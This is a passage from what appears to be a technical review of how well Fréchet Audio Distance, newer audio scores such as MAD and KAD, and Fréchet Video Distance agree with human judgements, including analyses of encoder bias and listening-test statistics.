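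Five clips per encoder are too few to establish a pattern. If the explanation is right, though, it would also affect scores of whole sets. A generator that produces slightly too much bagpipe music would score worse under VGGish than one that produces slightly too much piano, because the bagpipe embeddings lie further from the mean.

### Six encoders on speech and everyday sounds

*An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (Jeong, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of training tasks. The six encoders are VGGish, EnCodec, CLAP, AudioMAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of spectrograms), Wav2Vec 2.0 (trained on unlabelled speech) and Whisper (a speech recogniser). The sounds were 2,620 spoken sentences from LibriSpeech and 2,000 five-second environmental sounds, such as animals and machines, from ESC-50.

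Jeong altered every clip in a dataset and computed FAD between the altered set and the originals. Because both sets contain the same clips, an alteration with no effect on the embeddings gives exactly zero, which removes most of the sample-size bias. The alterations fall into four groups, or axes:

- **Recall** covers changes that Jeong considers natural variation: pitch shifts of one or two semitones, and playback 10% faster or slower at the same pitch. A high score means the encoder tolerates them.
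- **Precision** covers damage from white noise, low-pass filters and reverberation. Here and on the two remaining axes, a high score means that FAD responds strongly.
- **Semantic alignment** covers changes large enough to suggest a different source, namely pitch shifts of four or eight semitones and changes to the resonances of the sound.
- **Structural alignment** covers changes of order. Jeong played clips backwards, or cut them into pieces of between 0.1 and 1 second and shuffled the pieces.

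The raw scores are on very different scales. FAD with EnCodec reached 148.8 under the heaviest noise, while FAD with CLAP hardly reached 1. Jeong therefore converted each score to

$$S=\frac{\log(1+\mathrm{FAD})}{\log(1+\mathrm{FAD}_{\max})},$$

where $\mathrm{FAD}_{\max}$ is the highest score that the encoder gave for any alteration. Each entry below is an average of $S$ over the alterations on that axis, or one minus the average for recall.

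| Axis | Whisper | VGGish | AudioMAE | CLAP | EnCodec | Wav2Vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | **0.889** | 0.580 | 0.645 | 0.694 | 0.851 | 0.767 |
| Precision | 0.147 | 0.380 | **0.463** | 0.309 | 0.450 | 0.420 |
| Semantic alignment | 0.119 | **0.445** | 0.300 | 0.261 | 0.254 | 0.294 |
| Structural alignment | **0.495** | 0.140 | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.042 | 0.170 |

Comparisons between encoders need care, because the conversion does not fully remove the differences in scale. For an alteration that reaches a tenth of an encoder's maximum, $S$ is 0.55 with EnCodec but only 0.14 with CLAP. Multiplying all of CLAP's embeddings by 10 would raise that 0.14 to 0.52 without making the encoder any more sensitive. AudioMAE's narrow lead over EnCodec in precision could therefore be a result of scale. Comparisons within one encoder's column are safer.

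Whisper is the only encoder that scores higher for structure than for precision. FAD with Whisper rises sharply when the pieces of a clip are out of order but hardly changes when the clip has noise or reverberation. A speech recogniser has to produce the same transcript whether the room is quiet or noisy, and the order of sounds determines the words. A developer who used Whisper to evaluate a sound generator could miss severe hiss.

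VGGish is the only encoder that responded more to mild changes of pitch and speed (an average of 0.42, from its recall score) than to the damage on the precision axis (0.38). Raising the pitch by one semitone gave an $S$ of 0.36 with VGGish and 0.04 with Whisper. VGGish's response to downward shifts was only about 0.6 times its response to upward ones. Jeong warns that tuning a generator to lower its FAD could narrow its range of pitches and speeds, since the score penalises variation that listeners would accept.

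With EnCodec, FAD on speech differed by a factor of 32 between low-pass filters at 8,000 and 6,000 Hz, but there was no such jump for environmental sounds. Jeong attributes the jump to EnCodec concentrating its capacity on frequencies below 8,000 Hz.

Jeong also reports a correlation of −0.67 between structural and semantic scores across the encoders and presents it as a trade-off. But the correlation comes almost entirely from Whisper. Among the other five encoders it is −0.03, so there is little reason to think an encoder must score worse on one to score better on the other.

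The comparison also doesn't isolate the training task, although Jeong claims it does, because the encoders differ in design and in how much sound they process at once. VGGish processes 0.96 seconds at a time and Whisper up to 30, so Whisper could detect a change of order over several seconds regardless of its training. Jeong averaged the embeddings over each clip for every encoder except CLAP, which already produces one per clip. For VGGish, this departs from the original FAD, which treats every window as a separate item.

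Jeong's study used no listeners and no music. Its working assumption is that a shift of two semitones is natural variation and a shift of four is a change of source. For music this would often be wrong, since a singer two semitones above the band is out of tune. Some of the penalty for mild changes may also come from the processing, as it apparently did for Kilgour and colleagues. Stretching a sound without changing its pitch tends to smear it, and all six encoders responded more to the 10% changes of speed than to comparable pitch shifts. Even so, Jeong is right that papers should name their encoder and that developers should choose one that responds to the faults they care about.

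## Do audio scores agree with listeners?

Researchers test whether FAD agrees with listeners by asking people to judge a collection of recordings, computing FAD for the same recordings, and correlating the two. The results range from almost no agreement to a correlation of 0.85. Because a lower FAD is better, the correlations below have their signs adjusted so that a positive one always means recordings with better scores tended to get better ratings.

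### The founding listening test

Kilgour and colleagues took 300 five-second music clips and made 21 distorted copies of each, one for each distortion setting. With the clean original, each clip had 22 versions, which form 231 pairs, so the 20 raters made 69,300 comparisons in total. For each pair, a rater listened to both versions and chose the one that sounded more like a studio recording. Raters who were still undecided after hearing both versions twice could declare a tie.

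The team turned these choices into a ranking with a Plackett–Luce model. It gives every version a strength $\pi$ and assumes that version $i$ beats version $j$ with probability

$$\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the raters' choices most probable. The "worth" values in the paper are evidently logarithms of these strengths, since nearly all are negative. If they are natural logarithms, a version whose worth is 1 higher than its opponent's wins about 2.7 times as often as it loses.

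FAD correlated with worth at 0.52 and the signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR) at 0.39. Two simpler measures, which compare the audio with the original waveform and its spectrum, correlated at −0.15 and −0.01. Google Research's *Audio and Visual Quality Measurement Using Fréchet Distance* cited "high correlations" and 69,000 audio comparisons when it introduced FAD to a wider audience. The many comparisons make the estimate of each setting's worth precise, but the correlation is calculated from only 21 points, one per setting. If the settings are treated as a random sample of possible distortions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.78 for FAD and from −0.05 to 0.70 for SDR. Williams's test, which accounts for both correlations using the same settings, gives a p-value of about 0.67 for the difference. The study therefore gives some evidence that FAD tracks listeners' judgements, but it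 doesn't establish that FAD does so better than SDR.

Some of the individual settings show large errors:

| Distortion | Worth (higher is better) | FAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies above 5,000 Hz removed | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Frequencies below 400 Hz removed | −0.92 | 1.46 |
| Frequencies above 1,500 Hz removed | −1.26 | 2.39 |
| Moderate noise | −3.00 | 0.94 |
| Playing time cut by 20%, pitch rises | −3.60 | 0.82 |
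| Sound reduced to 4 bits per sample | −4.00 | 1.63 |

Raters only mildly disliked music with its bass removed and strongly disliked sped-up music, but the sped-up music had a much better FAD. Under the model, a rater would prefer the version without bass to the sped-up one about 94% of the time. Music with its high treble removed had the same FAD, 0.94, as music with moderate noise added, although raters would prefer the version without high treble about 95% of the time.

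Filters account for much of the disagreement. Recomputing the correlations from the published table without its four filter settings raises FAD's to 0.70 and lowers SDR's to −0.10. The results therefore depend heavily on the mix of distortions, which Kilgour and colleagues chose. Removing rows after seeing the results would not be a fair way to decide which metric is better.

### Ranking songs and ranking systems

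Gui and colleagues tested whether the FAD of a single song predicts how people rate that song, whereas a developer usually wants to know which of several generators is best. Ten participants, all recruited within Microsoft, listened to 300 ten-second excerpts: 100 real songs from FMA-Pop, 50 clips from MusicCaps, and 50 pieces from each of the generators Mubert, MusicLM and MusicGen. They rated the acoustic and musical quality of each excerpt on five-point scales.

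FAD scores computed with CLAP and LAION-CLAP agreed best with listeners' ratings of both acoustic and musical quality, and those computed with VGGish agreed poorly with both. Scores from the fourth layer of MERT agreed poorly with the ratings of acoustic quality and somewhat better with those of musical quality. The two CLAP encoders predicted musical quality better when the reference set was MusCC's studio recordings rather than MusicCaps.

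Gui and colleagues calculated a separate correlation within each of the five sources so that differences between the sources wouldn't affect the result. This is a reasonable way to study songs, but it doesn't show whether FAD ranks generators correctly. Suppose listeners rate three songs from generator A 3, 4 and 5, and the songs' FADs are 9, 8 and 7. They rate three songs from generator B 1, 2 and 3, and those songs' FADs are 5, 4 and 3. FAD orders the songs perfectly within each generator, but B has a lower (better) average FAD than A despite its worse ratings.

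The samples are also small. With 50 excerpts, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.61, so the test can distinguish a good encoder from a useless one but not two encoders of similar quality.

In *Evaluating generative audio systems and their metrics*, Vinay and Lerch (2022) compared how well three neural synthesizers, DDSP, NSynth and DiffWave, reproduced single instrument notes. They used a variant of MUSHRA, a standard listening test for audio quality. In a MUSHRA test, listeners hear several versions of a sound next to the original and rate each from 0 to 100. The versions include a hidden copy of the original, which shows whether the listener is paying attention, and a deliberately poor "anchor". Vinay and Lerch made the anchor by removing everything above 1,000 Hz and converting the sound to 8-bit audio.

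The listening results come from 24 of 77 participants, after excluding those who didn't finish or who rated the hidden original below 85 on average. Listeners rated DDSP and DiffWave at about 53 on average, with no significant difference between them, and NSynth at about 29. FAD was 1.15 for DDSP, 4.06 for NSynth and 7.95 for DiffWave. It ranked DiffWave last by a wide margin, although listeners rated it about the same as DDSP and much higher than NSynth.

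Ratings also varied with listeners' knowledge of sound synthesis. Those who knew a lot about it gave DiffWave 43 on average, while less knowledgeable listeners gave it 59. A panel of experts would have agreed slightly more with FAD, but would still have rated DiffWave well above NSynth's overall average.

### Environmental sounds

The clearest evidence that agreement depends on the encoder comes from a study of everyday noises, *Correlation of Fréchet Audio Distance With Human Perception of Environmental Audio* (Tailleur, Lee and colleagues, 2024). It used sounds from DCASE 2023, a research competition whose entrants had to generate dog barks, footsteps, gunshots, typing, vehicles, rain, and sneezes or coughs. Nine systems produced all seven categories, giving 63 combinations of system and category. A total of 91 listeners rated 20 sounds from each combination on audio quality and on how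 well they fitted the category.

Tailleur and colleagues computed FAD for each combination with several encoders and compared it with the average ratings using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. A version of PANNs that processes both the waveform and a spectrogram gave correlations above 0.5 for both ratings, followed by CLAP. VGGish gave correlations below 0.1, and those for MERT, which was trained on music, were also very weak. The music version of LAION-CLAP did worse than its general version.

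PANNs embeddings are longer than VGGish embeddings (2,048 numbers versus 128), so the team checked whether length explained the result. They used PCA to reduce every encoder's embeddings to 128 numbers, and the correlations fell by only about 0.01. The training labels are a more likely explanation. People labelled the PANNs training clips by listening to them, whereas the VGGish labels describe whole videos and may name things that make no sound.

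With 63 independent points, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval of about 0.29 to 0.67, much narrower than in the founding study. But the points come from only nine systems, and pooling the categories mixes differences between sounds with differences between systems. If all systems are bad at footsteps and good at rain, a score can correlate highly with listeners' ratings because it differs between footsteps and rain, even if it doesn't show which system is better at either. Within single categories, VGGish did well on gunshots and on sneezes and coughs, and extremely badly on the other five, though each of these correlations is based on only nine points.

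The choice of systems may have put VGGish at a disadvantage. The eight competition entries in the study were those with the best FAD scores. If the organisers computed these scores with VGGish, the usual choice, the entries would have had similar VGGish scores, leaving little variation to correlate with listeners' ratings. Later work has still adopted PANNs for this kind of sound. *SsgCaps* (2026), a dataset for testing generators of whole sound scenes, cites PANNs' better agreement with listeners.

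### Preferences for generated music, and MAD

*Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (Huang, Novack and colleagues, 2025) is the main test on text-to-music systems. The team gave 2,617 text prompts for instrumental music to seven openly available generators and collected judgements on 2,520 pairs of outputs, 120 for each pair of generators. Nine annotators chose which clip had the clearer sound (fidelity) and which was more musical, or declared a tie. They did not see the prompts, so that they would judge the music and not how well it followed instructions. The dataset is called MusicPrefs.

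The team pooled the two kinds of judgement and ranked the systems with a Bradley–Terry model, the pairwise version of Plackett–Luce. They compared this ranking with FAD and with their new score, the MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD). Lower values are better for both.

| System | Listeners' score | FAD with VGGish | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen, large | 24.2 (1st) | 5.65 (4th) | 2.74 (2nd) |
| MusicGen, medium | 17.3 (2nd) | 5.80 (5th) | 3.50 (3rd) |
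| MusicGen, small | 14.1 (3rd) | 6.03 (6th) | 3.93 (4th) |
| MusicLDM | 12.2 (4th) | 5.54 (1st) | 4.71 (5th) |
| Stable Audio Open | 11.4 (5th) | 5.55 (2nd) | 1.97 (1st) |
| AudioLDM2 | 10.8 (6th) | 5.63 (3rd) | 5.32 (6th) |
| Riffusion v1 | 10.0 (7th) | 7.99 (7th) | 5.48 (7th) |

Huang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of systems in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Seven systems make 21 pairs. FAD ordered 12 correctly and 9 incorrectly, so its τ is 3/21, or 0.14. Using LAION-CLAP instead of VGGish also gave 0.14. MAD ordered 17 correctly, for a τ of 0.62.

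In all nine of its errors, FAD ranked a MusicGen model below MusicLDM, Stable Audio Open or AudioLDM2. It ranked the three sizes of MusicGen in the correct order and correctly put Riffusion last. All four of MAD's errors involve Stable Audio Open, which it ranked first and listeners ranked fifth.

The paper calls MAD's correlation statistically significant, but its p-value is 0.07. With seven systems, a score would have to order 18 of the 21 pairs as listeners did for the p-value to fall below 0.05. The listeners' ranking is also uncertain towards the bottom, where, under the model, people would prefer the fourth-placed system to the seventh only 55% of the time. A ranking based only on the fidelity judgements, which are half of the pooled judgements, has a τ of just 0.71 with the pooled ranking, so MAD agrees with the pooled ranking almost as well as the fidelity judgements do.

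MAD replaces both the encoder and the Fréchet distance. Huang and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. They encode every clip with MERT and keep, for each position of the embedding, its highest value over the clip. This gives one embedding per clip, where FAD usually has one per window.
2. They sort the reference and generated embeddings into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points.
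3. They count what share of each set falls into each cluster, which gives two histograms.
4. They compare the histograms with MAUVE, a score that researchers developed for generated text. MAUVE mixes the histograms in varying proportions and measures how far each one is from the mixture. The results trace a curve, and the area under it runs from near 0 for sets that share no clusters to 1 for identical histograms.
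5. They take the negative logarithm, so that 0 is the best score and larger values are worse.

In a small example, there are two clusters. The reference clips split evenly between them, and the generated clips split 90 to 10. An equal mixture of the two histograms splits 70 to 30. The distance in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{r_i},$$

where $p$ is one of the histograms and $r$ is the mixture. It is 0.087 for the reference clips and 0.116 for the generated ones. MAUVE multiplies these by a constant, here 5, and converts them to $e^{-0.44}\approx0.65$ and $e^{-0.58}\approx0.56$, the coordinates of one point on the curve. If the histograms were identical, both coordinates would be 1. Because MAD counts clips cluster by cluster, it can detect clumps and gaps that leave the mean and covariance unchanged, which a Fréchet distance cannot.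 But it ignores differences within a cluster.

### What the synthetic tests add

Before collecting listeners' preferences, Huang and colleagues used artificial damage to choose among encoders and distances. They prepared four series of clip sets, each with 11 levels of damage, and checked whether each score ranked the levels correctly with FMA-Pop as the reference. In the first series, they added noise to recordings. In the second, they shifted notes in computer-rendered pieces by up to six semitones in pitch and a fifth of a second in time. In the third, MusicGen generated music in short blocks, with only the previous block as context. In the fourth, it generated 5,000 clips from fewer and fewer prompts. The table gives Kendall's τ for each series.

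| Damage | FAD with VGGish | FAD with LAION-CLAP | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong notes and timing | −0.69 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Short musical context | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Fewer different prompts | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With VGGish, FAD mostly improved as the notes got worse, partly because of the reference set. When the team used the undamaged pieces as the reference instead of FMA-Pop, FAD ordered the levels of damage almost perfectly with every encoder, so the embeddings did change with the damage. But rendered pieces differ from real recordings even before they are damaged, and scrambling their notes happened to move them closer to FMA-Pop. The founding study could not have revealed this problem because its reference and its damaged clips came from the same collection.

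The other lesson is that success on artificial damage does not guarantee agreement with listeners. FAD with LAION-CLAP matched MAD's average of 0.84 on these tests, then managed only 0.14 on MusicPrefs. (Huang and colleagues picked the best settings for each encoder in the synthetic tests, which may have flattered both scores.)

### The Kernel Audio Distance

In *KAD*, Chung, Eu and colleagues (2025) keep the embeddings but replace the Fréchet distance with MMD, the kernel-based distance. They present the resulting Kernel Audio Distance (KAD) as needing less computation than FAD and being more reliable with few samples.

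KAD uses a Gaussian kernel, and Chung and colleagues set its bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of reference embeddings. Multiplying all embeddings by a constant therefore doesn't change KAD, though it does change FAD. KAD values from different encoders still aren't comparable, because the encoders capture different properties of the audio.

*A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (2025) reports that KAD and MAD both correlate better with human preferences than FAD does. The evidence for KAD comes from the same DCASE sound effects that Tailleur and colleagues used, so it doesn't directly concern music. Huang and colleagues add that the ratings of those sounds reflect fit to a category as well as quality. In their own synthetic tests, MMD's average τ ranged from 0.34 with MERT to 0.92 with embeddings from Jukebox, a music generator. Changing the distance therefore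 does not make the choice of encoder less important.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences*, applied MAD and KAD to five music generators: JASCO, MusicGen, Stable Audio Open, DiffRhythm and YuE. In place of a new listening test, they used Audiobox Aesthetics, a network trained on human ratings to predict qualities such as how enjoyable a clip is. They first checked the network against the individual choices listeners made in MusicPrefs. Its best measure agreed with them on the more musical clip 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so it is a weak substitute for listeners.

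MusicGen and JASCO were closest to the real recordings in MusicCaps by both distances, with MusicGen first by MAD and JASCO first by KAD. JASCO also had the highest predicted enjoyment score, 7.33, but YuE came second with 7.08 despite being among the furthest from MusicCaps. The real recordings scored only 6.21, lower than four of the five generators. If the predictor is roughly right, a generator that matched MusicCaps more closely could become less enjoyable. YuE and DiffRhythm produce songs from lyrics, often much longer than the ten-second clips in MusicCaps, so some of their distance reflects the kind of music they make.

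### Comparing a recording with its own original

FAD agrees best with listeners on compressed audio. In *Towards Evaluating Generative Audio*, Biswas and Villemoes (2025) used ratings from a large MUSHRA listening test run by MPEG, the body that standardises audio and video compression. In that test, 66 listeners rated 24 excerpts of speech, music and mixed sound, compressed by three methods to between 8 and 24 kilobits per second. Biswas and Villemoes measured the distance between each compressed excerpt and its original. Each excerpt provides enough embeddings to fit a mean and covariance.

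They mainly wanted to know whether neural codecs, networks that compress and rebuild sound, make good encoders for this purpose. They tested EnCodec, DAC, and DACe, their own improved version of DAC. The table gives the Pearson correlations between the listeners' ratings and the scores computed with these and some other encoders.

| Encoder | FAD | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP, music version | 0.85 | 0.76 |
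| OpenL3, music version with 128 bands | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| DACe | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| DAC, 16 kilobits per second | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| CLAP | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| EnCodec | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The codecs that rebuild sound more faithfully gave higher correlations with listeners' ratings, but the best encoders were not codecs. Biswas and Villemoes suggest that codecs did worse because they were trained on a narrower task and with about a tenth as much data.

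FAD beat MMD for nine of the 11 encoders in the full comparison. Biswas and Villemoes call this consistent, but EnCodec was an exception, and so was a version of OpenL3 with 256 frequency bands, for which MMD reached 0.79 and FAD only 0.65 when the deliberately muffled anchors were left out. They used the same median rule for the kernel as KAD. They suspect that FAD did better because means and covariances vary less from sample to sample than the finer details that a kernel also captures.

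These results don't contradict the case for KAD, because the task is different. A compressed excerpt contains the same music as its original, so almost any difference between their embeddings must come from the compression. When FAD compares new compositions with a general reference set, the embeddings also differ because the music does. Biswas and Villemoes describe their test as a necessary first check, because an encoder that fails it is unlikely to succeed with generated audio, though one that passes may still fail.

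### Whether the parts of a song fit together

Some generators add a part, called a stem, to existing music, such as drums to a song that has none. The stem has to match the rest of the song in rhythm and harmony. In *PHALAR*, Marincione, Mancusi and colleagues (2026) had three systems generate bass and drum stems. They then collected 880 ratings from 22 listeners, who scored how well each stem fitted its song on a scale of 1 to 5.

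| Source of the stem | Listeners | FAD with LAION-CLAP | FAD with MERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 3.86 | – | – |
| Moises | 3.04 | 0.350 | 10.6 |
| STAGE | 2.77 | 0.427 | 12.5 |
| Stable Audio with ControlNet | 2.55 | 0.564 | 10.7 |

With MERT, FAD put the last two systems in the wrong order, which Marincione and colleagues cite as evidence against FAD. With LAION-CLAP, it matched the listeners' order. Neither result is strong evidence, since a random ranking of three systems would match the listeners' order one time in six.

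Their argument from principle is stronger. They computed FAD on the generated stems alone, without the songs. Shuffling the stems so that every song got drums meant for another would leave the set of stems, and therefore FAD, unchanged, even though hardly any of the drums would fit their new songs.

PHALAR, the network they propose instead, compares a stem with the particular song it belongs to. They trained it to identify parts from the same recording and designed it to preserve timing that most encoders average away. Its scores for individual stems had a correlation of 0.39 with the ratings, compared with 0.29 for the enjoyment score from Audiobox Aesthetics, which is not designed to detect whether parts fit together. The difference between the two correlations was not statistically significant.

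### Why the results differ

With VGGish, the correlation with listeners was 0.52 on damaged copies of real music and almost zero on generated sounds. *MuQ-Eval* (2026), which introduces a score for single pieces of generated music, contrasts the τ of 0.14 for VGGish on music with the correlation above 0.5 for PANNs on environmental sound. These figures differ in both encoder and type of correlation. Spearman's correlation for VGGish on the same seven music systems is 0.04, in line with the value below 0.1 that Tailleur and colleagues found for VGGish on environmental sound. A likely reason for the lower correlation on generated sounds is that damaged copies share their musical content with the originals, while generators also differ in the instruments and styles they produce, and VGGish is sensitive to those differences too.

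No other encoder is reliable for every kind of sound either, so an encoder's success on one kind is weak evidence that it will work on another. The music version of LAION-CLAP had the highest correlation on compressed audio but did worse than the general version on environmental sounds. The LAION-CLAP score that Huang and colleagues tested was no better than VGGish at ranking music generators.

These contrasts look sharper than they are because the studies compare so few systems. Researchers often collect thousands of judgements, but a ranking of three or seven generators can easily change when one more is added. In *MuQ-Eval*'s summary of a larger study, *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025), every score misranked at least one system. Ranking every system correctly is a strict standard, and MAD doesn't meet it on MusicPrefs either.

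Finally, the studies asked listeners different questions. Asking which clip sounds more like a studio recording favours a clean sound, which a distance from studio recordings might be expected to capture. FAD partly or wholly lacks the information needed to judge which clip is more musical or whether the drums suit the song. Modrzejewski and colleagues recommend MUSHRA where a meaningful original exists, as with compression, and preference tests for free generation, which has none. By that standard, only MusicPrefs and the larger preference study asked listeners a suitable question about open-ended music generation. A developer choosing between two music generators with similar FADs should therefore run a preference test instead of relying on the score.

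## What video encoders see and miss

A generated video can look wrong even when each frame looks good, because a face flickers or an arm changes shape from frame to frame. Whether FVD detects such faults depends on its encoder, I3D, which was trained to recognize human actions. A single frame is often enough to identify an action, so I3D could do much of its task without learning about movement.

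### From frames to 400 action scores

Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, built I3D by extending Inception-v1, an earlier relative of the image network used for FID, through time. Inception-v1's filters are small squares of weights that slide over a picture. They turned each N × N square into an N × N × N cube by repeating it N times along the time axis and dividing the weights by N. When every frame of a video is the same photograph, the extended network responds exactly as the image network did to that photograph. I3D therefore started with everything the image network had learned from ImageNet but no information about movement, because a filter with equal weights along the time axis gives the same response whatever the order of the frames it covers.

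I3D learned about the order of frames from Kinetics-400, which has 240,000 training clips of about ten seconds each. Carreira and Zisserman note that distinguishing some of its classes, such as different types of swimming, requires reasoning about time, while distinguishing others, such as playing different wind instruments, depends more on the object. An image network that classified 25 frames separately and averaged its predictions, and so couldn't use movement, chose the right action out of 400 for 62.2% of the test clips, compared with 71.1% for I3D. Adding a second I3D that received optical flow, a map of how each pixel moves between frames, raised this to 74.2%, so the first I3D, which is the only one FVD uses, had missed some useful movement.

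The FVD computation runs as follows:

1. Resize the frames to 224 × 224 pixels and stack them in order. Sixteen frames is a common length.
2. Pass the stack through I3D. Three of its layers halve the number of time steps, so 16 frames shrink to two steps.
3. Average over the picture area and over neighbouring time steps, which leaves 1,024 numbers.
4. Convert these to 400 logits, one raw score per action, with a linear layer. A longer clip leaves several time steps, and I3D averages their logits.
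5. Fit one Gaussian to the logits of the real videos and another to those of the generated videos, and compute the Fréchet distance.

FVD describes every video by how strongly it suggests each of 400 human actions, even if the video shows a robot arm or a cloudy sky.

Unterthiner and colleagues chose the logits because scores computed from them tracked the amount of distortion in damaged videos well. The other candidates were I3D's last pooling layer and the same two layers of a version trained on the larger Kinetics-600. A preliminary comparison with a human ranking of generated videos supported the choice. But the team used rank correlation, which measures only whether the score rises with the damage, not by how much. Scores of 100, 101 and 102 give the same result as scores of 100, 200 and 300, so an encoder could do well on this test while hardly responding to some kinds of damage.

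### Eight ways to damage a video

The tests used BAIR's robot videos and two collections of human action videos, Kinetics-400 and HMDB51. Four of the distortions damage single frames, and four disturb the sequence of frames.

| Distortion | Effect | Range of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Black rectangle | Covers part of each frame | 15% to 75% of the image size |
| Gaussian blur | Smooths each frame | Width of 1 to 5 |
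| Gaussian noise | Mixes random noise into each frame | 15% to 75% noise |
| Salt and pepper | Turns random pixels black or white | Probability of 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Local swaps | Exchanges random frames with a neighbour | 4 to 24 swaps |
| Global swaps | Exchanges random pairs of frames anywhere in the clip | 4 to 24 swaps |
| Interleaving | Weaves together frames from different videos | 2 to 6 videos |
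| Switching | Jumps to another video partway through | After up to 5 frames |

Every version of FVD detected all eight distortions to some degree. The frame-by-frame baseline, which averages Inception embeddings, was weaker on the four that disturb the sequence. It cannot respond to swaps, because exchanging two frames leaves the average unchanged. It can respond to interleaving, because averages over frames from several videos vary less than averages over frames from one, which shrinks the covariance.

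The study showed that FVD captures information about time, which a frame-by-frame FID mostly lacks, but not how much FVD depends on time compared with the look of each frame. The sequence distortions are also unlike the faults of real generators, which rarely put frames in the wrong order or insert frames from an unrelated video.

### Flicker with equal damage per frame

Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, raised that last objection and tested how much weight FVD gives to time. They distorted the same real videos in two ways. In one version, they applied the same distortion to every frame of a clip, so the clip looked damaged but moved smoothly. In the other, they drew a new distortion of the same strength for every frame, so the clip also flickered. They used motion blur, which smears a frame in one direction, and elastic distortion, which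 stretches it locally.

The team took 2,048 clips from each of six datasets and averaged the scores over five strengths. The individual frames in the two versions were almost equally damaged, with FIDs that differed by no more than 1.1%, so any larger rise in FVD must come from the flicker. The table gives that rise for I3D and a newer encoder, VideoMAE-v2.

| Dataset | Motion blur, I3D | Motion blur, VideoMAE-v2 | Elastic, I3D | Elastic, VideoMAE-v2 |
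|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 17% | 213% | 73% | 435% |
| Sky Time-lapse | 36% | 473% | 123% | 641% |
| FaceForensics (people talking) | 4% | 259% | 51% | 488% |
| Taichi-HD | 18% | 218% | 82% | 808% |
| Something-Something-v2 (handling objects) | 14% | 246% | 57% | 252% |
| Kinetics-400 | 16% | 206% | 76% | 351% |

Flicker hardly raised the FVD computed with I3D when the distortion was motion blur, least of all on talking faces, but raised it substantially when the distortion was elastic. Ge and colleagues' conclusion that FVD is "highly insensitive" to temporal quality is therefore too strong as a general statement. The bias can still reverse a ranking. In one example, they made the flickering version's distortion slightly milder, and its FVD was 310.52, better than the steady version's 317.10, although the flicker was severe and obvious. Luo and colleagues also found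 I3D insensitive to distortions in time.

The percentages exaggerate the advantage of VideoMAE-v2, because a rise looks larger when it starts from a lower base. On UCF-101, steady elastic distortion scored 979 with I3D and 222 with VideoMAE-v2, and flicker added 715 and 965, respectively. The two encoders have different units, but their scores can be compared by dividing them by those of a real generator. DIGAN, a video generator also tested on UCF-101, scored 562 with I3D and 378 with VideoMAE-v2. In multiples of DIGAN's score, the steady distortion scored 1.7 with I3D and 0.6 with VideoMAE-v2, and the flicker added 1.3 and 2.6. By this measure, VideoMAE-v2 is about twice as sensitive as I3D to flicker and about a third as sensitive to damaged frames.

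I3D also responded less to damage in videos unlike its training data. Steady motion blur produced an FVD of 1,460 on UCF-101 but only 211 on time-lapse videos of skies. This may be partly because blur changes clouds less than it changes gymnasts. FID was also lower on the sky videos, but the drop was smaller, from 133 to 79.

### Why I3D favours single frames

Ge and colleagues blame the task I3D was trained on. Only one Kinetics class involves a saxophone, so a network can recognise "playing saxophone" from the instrument alone. Such training does little to make the network track whether the musician's fingers move naturally.

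VideoMAE-v2 instead learned to fill in hidden patches of unlabelled videos, which requires information from earlier and later frames. The version in the table above was then trained further on Something-Something-v2, where the classes are movements and the same kinds of objects appear in many of them. To find out which part of this training matters, the team repeated the UCF-101 test with other encoders.

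| Encoder | Training | Rise from flicker, motion blur | Rise from flicker, elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | Naming Kinetics actions | 17% | 73% |
| TimeSformer | Naming Kinetics actions | 4% | 20% |
| TimeSformer | Naming Something-Something-v2 actions | 8% | 52% |
| VideoMAE-v1 | Filling in patches, on Kinetics | 76% | 151% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | Filling in patches only | 114% | 641% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | Filling in patches, then naming Kinetics actions | 22% | 93% |
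| VideoMAE-v2 | Filling in patches, then naming Something-Something-v2 actions | 213% | 435% |

VideoMAE-v1 and the Kinetics version of TimeSformer make the cleanest comparison because they are about the same size and were trained on the same videos. VideoMAE-v1, which was trained to fill in missing patches, responded far more to flicker, and Ge and colleagues conclude that this kind of training accounts for most of the improvement.

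The last two rows complicate that conclusion. Both networks were first trained to fill in patches, but further training on Kinetics labels brought the first almost back to I3D's level, at least on UCF-101. On time-lapse skies with motion blur, its score still rose by 184%, against 36% for I3D. Training a network to fill in patches helps, but later training can undo much of the benefit, so "FVD with VideoMAE" doesn't fully describe a score unless the paper also names the version.

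Switching to VideoMAE-v2 increases the embedding size from 400 numbers to 1,408. If all directions had equal variance, the sample-size bias would be about 12 times as large relative to the variance of one direction. The network's computation also grows with the square of the amount of video it processes at once, which makes long clips slow to process.

### Good scores without any movement

Besides flicker, a video can have the temporal fault of not moving at all. Ge and colleagues generated 16,384 videos from each of several models and froze every video by repeating its first frame 16 times. To search for the selection of frozen videos with the lowest FVD, they gave each video a weight, adjusted the weights to reduce the score, and drew 2,048 videos according to the weights. This selection could improve the pictures and their variety but couldn't add movement.

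| Model and dataset | Encoder | Original videos | Frozen | Frozen and selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGAN, Sky Time-lapse | I3D | 157 | 231 | 116 |
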